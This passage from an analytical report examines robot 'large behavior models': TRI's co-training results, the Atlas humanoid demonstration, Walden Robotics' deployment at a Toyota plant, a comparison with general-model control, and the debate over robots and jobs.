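A policy trained on all the useful data succeeded in 72.6% of simulated rollouts on tasks for which it had seen no demonstrations. This is a modest version of what Tedrake had hoped for in 2023, a robot performing a skill that nobody had taught it. The objects and surroundings were familiar, and some tasks recombined things the robot had already learned, such as putting a familiar object in a new place.

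Lin and colleagues also finetuned this policy on three new real tasks, with 200 demonstrations each. The tasks averaged 13 steps and included packing a string bag and putting away clean dishes. Average task completion was 90.2%, significantly higher than for either a policy pretrained only on robot data or a single-task policy. This measure gives credit for partly finished tasks, so a robot that missed one of 13 steps every time would score 92% without ever finishing a task.

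Co-training also reduced the 2025 model's main weakness, poor instruction following, but did not eliminate it. In tests on real robots, the team placed six to eight objects on a table and asked the policy to move one. Some instructions used indirect wording, such as "writing tools" for pens, and others named objects missing from TRI's robot data. Average task completion reached 69.4%, which Lin and colleagues describe as a 45.3% improvement over a VLA trained only on TRI's robot data. If that is a relative gain, the robot-data-only VLA scored about 48%.

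That simpler VLA had a far larger language model than the 2025 LBM, so the small language encoder was probably only part of the problem. Even with co-training, the best policy missed almost a third of the steps in simple pick-and-place tasks.

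## Demonstrations and factory use: Atlas and Walden Robotics

In TRI's controlled trials, the robots worked at a table. Developers have also used LBMs on a walking humanoid and in a car plant. The companies do not appear to have published success rates for either, so most of the evidence is a video, a technical description and their own statements.

### An LBM on a walking robot

In October 2024, TRI agreed to work with Boston Dynamics, which makes the humanoid robot Atlas. Tedrake co-led the project with Scott Kuindersma of Boston Dynamics. Toyota Research Institute (2024) promised "rigorous hardware and simulation evaluation" to show that pretrained models let a robot learn new whole-body skills quickly.

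On 20 August 2025, the partners released a video of Atlas walking, crouching and lifting as it sorted and packed parts. Toyota Research Institute (2025) said developers could now add such abilities "without writing a single new line of code", almost the wording it had used in 2023. The single network that controlled the whole body was a bigger novelty, because earlier humanoids typically had one system for walking and balance and another for the arms.

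TRI described this as "direct control of the entire robot", which is a slight overstatement. According to a technical post by Boston Dynamics, the policy sends its commands through the same interface as a human operator. A lower-level controller then keeps Atlas balanced and stops its limbs from hitting each other. Nobody wrote code for the new task, but it relied on years of earlier code, including this controller, which Boston Dynamics had already used for parkour and dance.

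To record demonstrations, an operator wears a virtual-reality headset that shows the view from Atlas's head cameras. If the operator moves a hand 1 cm, the robot's hand moves 1 cm. In the first version, the operator could make Atlas crouch and reach but not take a step. The team then added foot trackers so that Atlas also copied the operator's stance and steps. Atlas needs this stance control even to pick parts out of a low bin, because it has to spread its feet and bend its knees to avoid hitting the bin.

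The Atlas policy plans over the same length of time as the tabletop LBM but controls much more of the robot:

| | Tabletop LBM | Atlas LBM |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras | Up to six, above the scene and on the wrists | Stereo cameras in the head |
| What it controls | Position, orientation and opening of two grippers | Hands, gripper joints, torso, neck and feet |
| Movements per second | 10 | 30 |
| Length of each plan | 16 steps (1.6 seconds) | 48 steps (1.6 seconds) |
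| Carried out before replanning | 8 steps (0.8 seconds) | Usually 24 steps (0.8 seconds) |
| Training method | Diffusion | Flow matching |

The network has 450 million parameters. Its training data came from Atlas, from a test stand with only Atlas's upper body, from TRI's own robots and from simulation. Like the tabletop model, it takes no touch input, although the operator's equipment provides tactile feedback. Boston Dynamics lists touch-based control of grip force as future work.

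The policy also predicts when each movement should happen, so engineers can shorten the intervals to make the robot work faster than in the demonstrations. Boston Dynamics found that it could usually run policies at 1.5 to 2 times the original speed without significantly affecting performance. At double speed, Atlas would replan every 0.4 seconds.

### What the Atlas video shows

In the main task, Atlas unloads a cart of parts for Spot, the company's four-legged robot. It folds the legs and puts them on a shelf, pulls out a bin for the face plates, then turns around and moves the remaining parts from another bin into a truck. A single policy controls Atlas throughout the uncut video. The policy receives a new written instruction at the start of each of the three stages, so the video does not show whether it can plan the job itself.

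While Atlas worked, researchers closed the lid of a box and slid the box across the floor, and the robot adjusted. The first versions of the policy could not handle a closed lid or a dropped part, so the team recorded demonstrations of recovering from such problems and retrained the network without changing the algorithm. The new recordings addressed TRI's 2023 complaint that its demonstrations were "too clean". But this means Atlas had trained on examples of at least one of the disturbances in the video, and handling such a problem is much easier than handling one that nobody anticipated.

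The video is uncut, so it cannot be a combination of the best parts of several attempts, but like the 2023 videos, it does not show how often the robot fails. Boston Dynamics' post gives the robot's joints, cameras and network size, but not the success rate, the number of attempts or the amount of training data. Some of these figures probably exist, because the team tested its policies on a set of tasks and could hardly have judged the effect of extra speed without measurements.

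On the test stand, one policy also tied rope, flipped a barstool, spread a tablecloth and handled a 22-pound car tire. These tasks are impressive for a single network, and the rope and tablecloth tasks would be extremely hard to program by hand. The post gives no success rates for them either.

In January 2026, Boston Dynamics formed a second AI partnership, with Google DeepMind. Boston Dynamics (2026) said the companies would put DeepMind's Gemini Robotics models on the new Atlas, starting with work for the car industry. It is unclear whether TRI's work on Atlas continues.

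### Who left TRI

Walden Robotics spun out of TRI the same month, with Tedrake as chief executive. The company is based in Cambridge, Massachusetts, though the title of Caproasia's *China AI Robotics Startup Walden Robotics Raised $300 Million at $1.1 Billion* (2026) wrongly places it in China. The article lists seven founders, four of whom (Tedrake, Ben Burchfiel, Siyuan Feng and Kerri Fetzer-Borelli) were among the five TRI leaders on the Atlas project's LBM team.

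TRI therefore lost most of the people who had led this work, though not necessarily most of the researchers. Burchfiel had helped lead a robot-learning team of more than 60, according to 智东西's *成立半年融资3亿美元，这家工业通用机器人公司成新晋独角兽* (2026), a Chinese report on the launch. Shortly before the split, TRI's website listed three lines of LBM research: data and policies, robots and simulation, and learning from video by predicting what happens next. TRI published the co-training study and the archive of trial results after the split, but much of that work probably predates it. TRI does not appear to have said since then which lines it has kept.

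### Work at the Toyota plant

Walden launched publicly in July 2026 with $300 million in funding and a valuation of $1.1 billion, as Axios (2026) reported. Toyota and the venture firm Deviation Capital led the round, and Nvidia and Boeing also invested.

By then its robots were already working at a Toyota plant in North America. They load and unload car parts, clean machinery and gather the parts needed for an assembly step, a task called kitting. The Next Web's *Walden Robotics launches with $300M, and its factory humanoids have no legs* reported that the robots had been in production since February and that one was working eight-hour shifts beside people. Stevens (2026), in *Data centers to factory floors*, wrote that full shifts began in May. The robots most likely began with limited production work and reached full shifts a few months later.

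The robots have a humanoid upper body with two arms, on a wheeled or fixed base. Boston Dynamics had called stepping and precise foot placement "critical" to realistic tasks that involve both moving around and handling objects. But Tedrake, who had co-led that project, told Bloomberg that people on the factory floor "aren't ready" for legs and "don't want them yet". Safety is a large part of the reason. A wheeled robot can stop when someone comes close, while a walking robot has to keep balancing. According to i-SCOOP, established safety standards already cover rolling machines, but those for walking robots are less mature. Wheels also leave room for larger batteries and more computing power, which helps the robot work a full shift. They do need a floor the robot can roll on, which a car plant has.

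Factory use also changed the technology. Tedrake said in The Robot Report's *Walden Robotics launches at $1.1B valuation for general-purpose robots* (2026) that off-the-shelf equipment "isn't quite ready", so Walden builds its own hardware as well as its software. He also said that deployment "forces us to train the models differently", but did not explain how. The factory model may therefore differ considerably from the one TRI tested in 2025.

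### Learning on the job and asking for help

Walden deploys robots before they can work perfectly on their own. In CoreWeave's *Rapidly Deploying Useful General-Purpose Robots at Walden Robotics* (2026), the summary of an October talk, co-founder Adrien Gaidon described autonomy as "a ratio" that improves with data from real work and human feedback. In a broadcast interview that Stevens wrote up, Gaidon said a machine that cannot keep learning becomes "a burden" when the factory changes its process. NextView, one of Walden's investors, wrote that the robots ask people for help when they need it.

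Walden has not published the ratio, and small differences in it matter. Suppose a robot loads one part a minute, or 480 in an eight-hour shift. If it handles 95% of them alone, someone has to help 24 times a shift. At 99% it needs help about five times a shift, and at 99.9% about once every two shifts. A worker would have to stay near the robot at 95%, but one person could look after many robots at 99.9%.

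It also matters whether a line worker or a Walden engineer helps the robot. A line worker who straightens a part loses a few seconds, but if an engineer takes over by remote control, the customer is getting some human labor along with the robot. Walden has not said which is typical, or how a robot determines that it needs help. Detecting that need is difficult. In TRI's trials, the pretrained LBM often handled the wrong object, and a robot that did so without detecting the error would not request help.

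### What the factory evidence is worth

No published figures can be found for the robots' success rate, how often people intervene, how many parts the robots handle per hour or how long a new job takes to teach. The closest is The Robot Report's account, which says Walden went from a first pilot to production in under two months. This is fast for a new company, but much longer than an afternoon. Those weeks presumably included installation and safety checks as well as teaching, which suggests teaching a skill is only a small part of putting a robot to work.

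Even so, months of factory work are better evidence of usefulness than a video. A robot on an eight-hour shift repeats its job far more often than any laboratory trial requires, and its failures delay production. NextView, an investor in the company, makes a fair point that a production line "punishes even small failures". Toyota has kept the robots, which suggests that they do something useful or that Toyota expects them to soon.

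It is weaker evidence that the robots pay for themselves. Walden charges customers a fee to use its robots instead of selling them, and it has not disclosed what Toyota pays. Toyota also co-led the funding round and owns the institute that developed the technology, so it has reasons to be patient that another manufacturer would not. Tedrake said that "success is not assured" and pointed to the unit economics, meaning what each robot earns compared with what it costs. Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the vacuum-robot maker iRobot, is more critical. In 2025, before Walden existed, he predicted that much of the money being spent on humanoids in general would disappear, as quoted in Fortune (2026).

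Neither the Atlas demonstrations nor the factory deployment shows how much pretraining helped. That would require testing the policy against a single-task baseline on the same robot, as TRI did in its tabletop experiments. Without that comparison, a good result could also come from better hardware, cleaner demonstrations, a more predictable workplace or people who step in at the right time. NextView's account of its investment mentions TRI's finding of "three to five times less data" close to the factory deployment, but TRI got that result with other robots doing other tasks.

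### Robots without a learned action policy

A rival approach uses a general-purpose AI model instead of an LBM to direct the robot. *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026), from Stanford and Caltech, used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to run a Unitree G1 humanoid in a kitchen that was new to it. The robot first explored the room, and Astra built a simulated copy of the room. Astra then chose from a library of ready-made skills, such as walking, picking things up and opening drawers. The robot threw away spoiled cartons and fetched medicine from a drawer with no additional policy training. This approach doesn't require new demonstrations for each errand, provided that the library covers it. LBMs look stronger on speed and dexterity. Atlas's policy outputs 30 movements a second, whereas Williams (2026), in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, reported that Astra has to pause for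 seconds at a time when it controls movements directly, and is far too large to run on board a robot. HomeBody's clip of the robot taking an object out of a drawer plays at 4 to 14 times normal speed, and its skills include nothing like tying rope. No running cost per task can be found for either approach. Astra is quickly strengthening the case for general models, though. It briefly led RoboDojo, a robot-control benchmark, ahead of specialized models such as π0.5. Williams also expects developers to use Astra to generate simulations and training data, which could benefit LBMs too.

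### "Amplify, not replace"

TRI has long said that its robots should help people rather than replace them. Pratt spoke of working to "amplify people" when the Atlas partnership began, and the headline of Toyota Research Institute's *Toyota joins race for humanoid robot workers, pledges to amplify — not replace* called this a pledge. Toyota says on its website that robotics and AI "should not replace the human". Tedrake told The Robot Report that Walden and Toyota share this mission.

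The factory jobs do not fit the slogan easily. People in car plants load machines, clean them and gather parts every day, and a robot that does this for eight hours is doing work a person could be paid to do. According to Stevens, Gaidon answered that the United States has half a million unfilled machinist jobs, and that part of a machinist's work needs no craft or creativity. Gaidon also said that manufacturers had either failed to automate these tasks or never tried.

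The first argument is reasonable where a plant cannot hire enough people. If a robot loads the machines, one machinist can run more of them. But kitting is not a machinist's job, and a national shortage does not mean that this plant had vacancies. The second argument weakens the slogan, because if nobody has automated a necessary task, people are probably still doing it. Woven by Toyota, the group's software company, says Toyota's wider AI program aims to "amplify team member productivity". Higher productivity can mean more cars from the same workers or the same number of cars from fewer workers.

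Toyota's Canadian operation makes a similar case for Digit, a humanoid from Agility Robotics that it uses in a separate project. According to Global News, the companies argued that automating repetitive, tiring tasks would reduce strain and free employees for "more value-added work". The trade publication Automotive Manufacturing Solutions was more cautious about that project, describing the car industry's unionized workers as "alert to the implications of automation". No independent study of Walden's effect on jobs can be found, and neither Walden nor Toyota appears to have said what happened to the people who used to do the robots' work.

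Tedrake was less categorical when he spoke to Automated. He said he had been spending a lot of time with labor economists and people the technology might affect, and that success would "change the very nature of work". He hoped the effect would be hugely positive.
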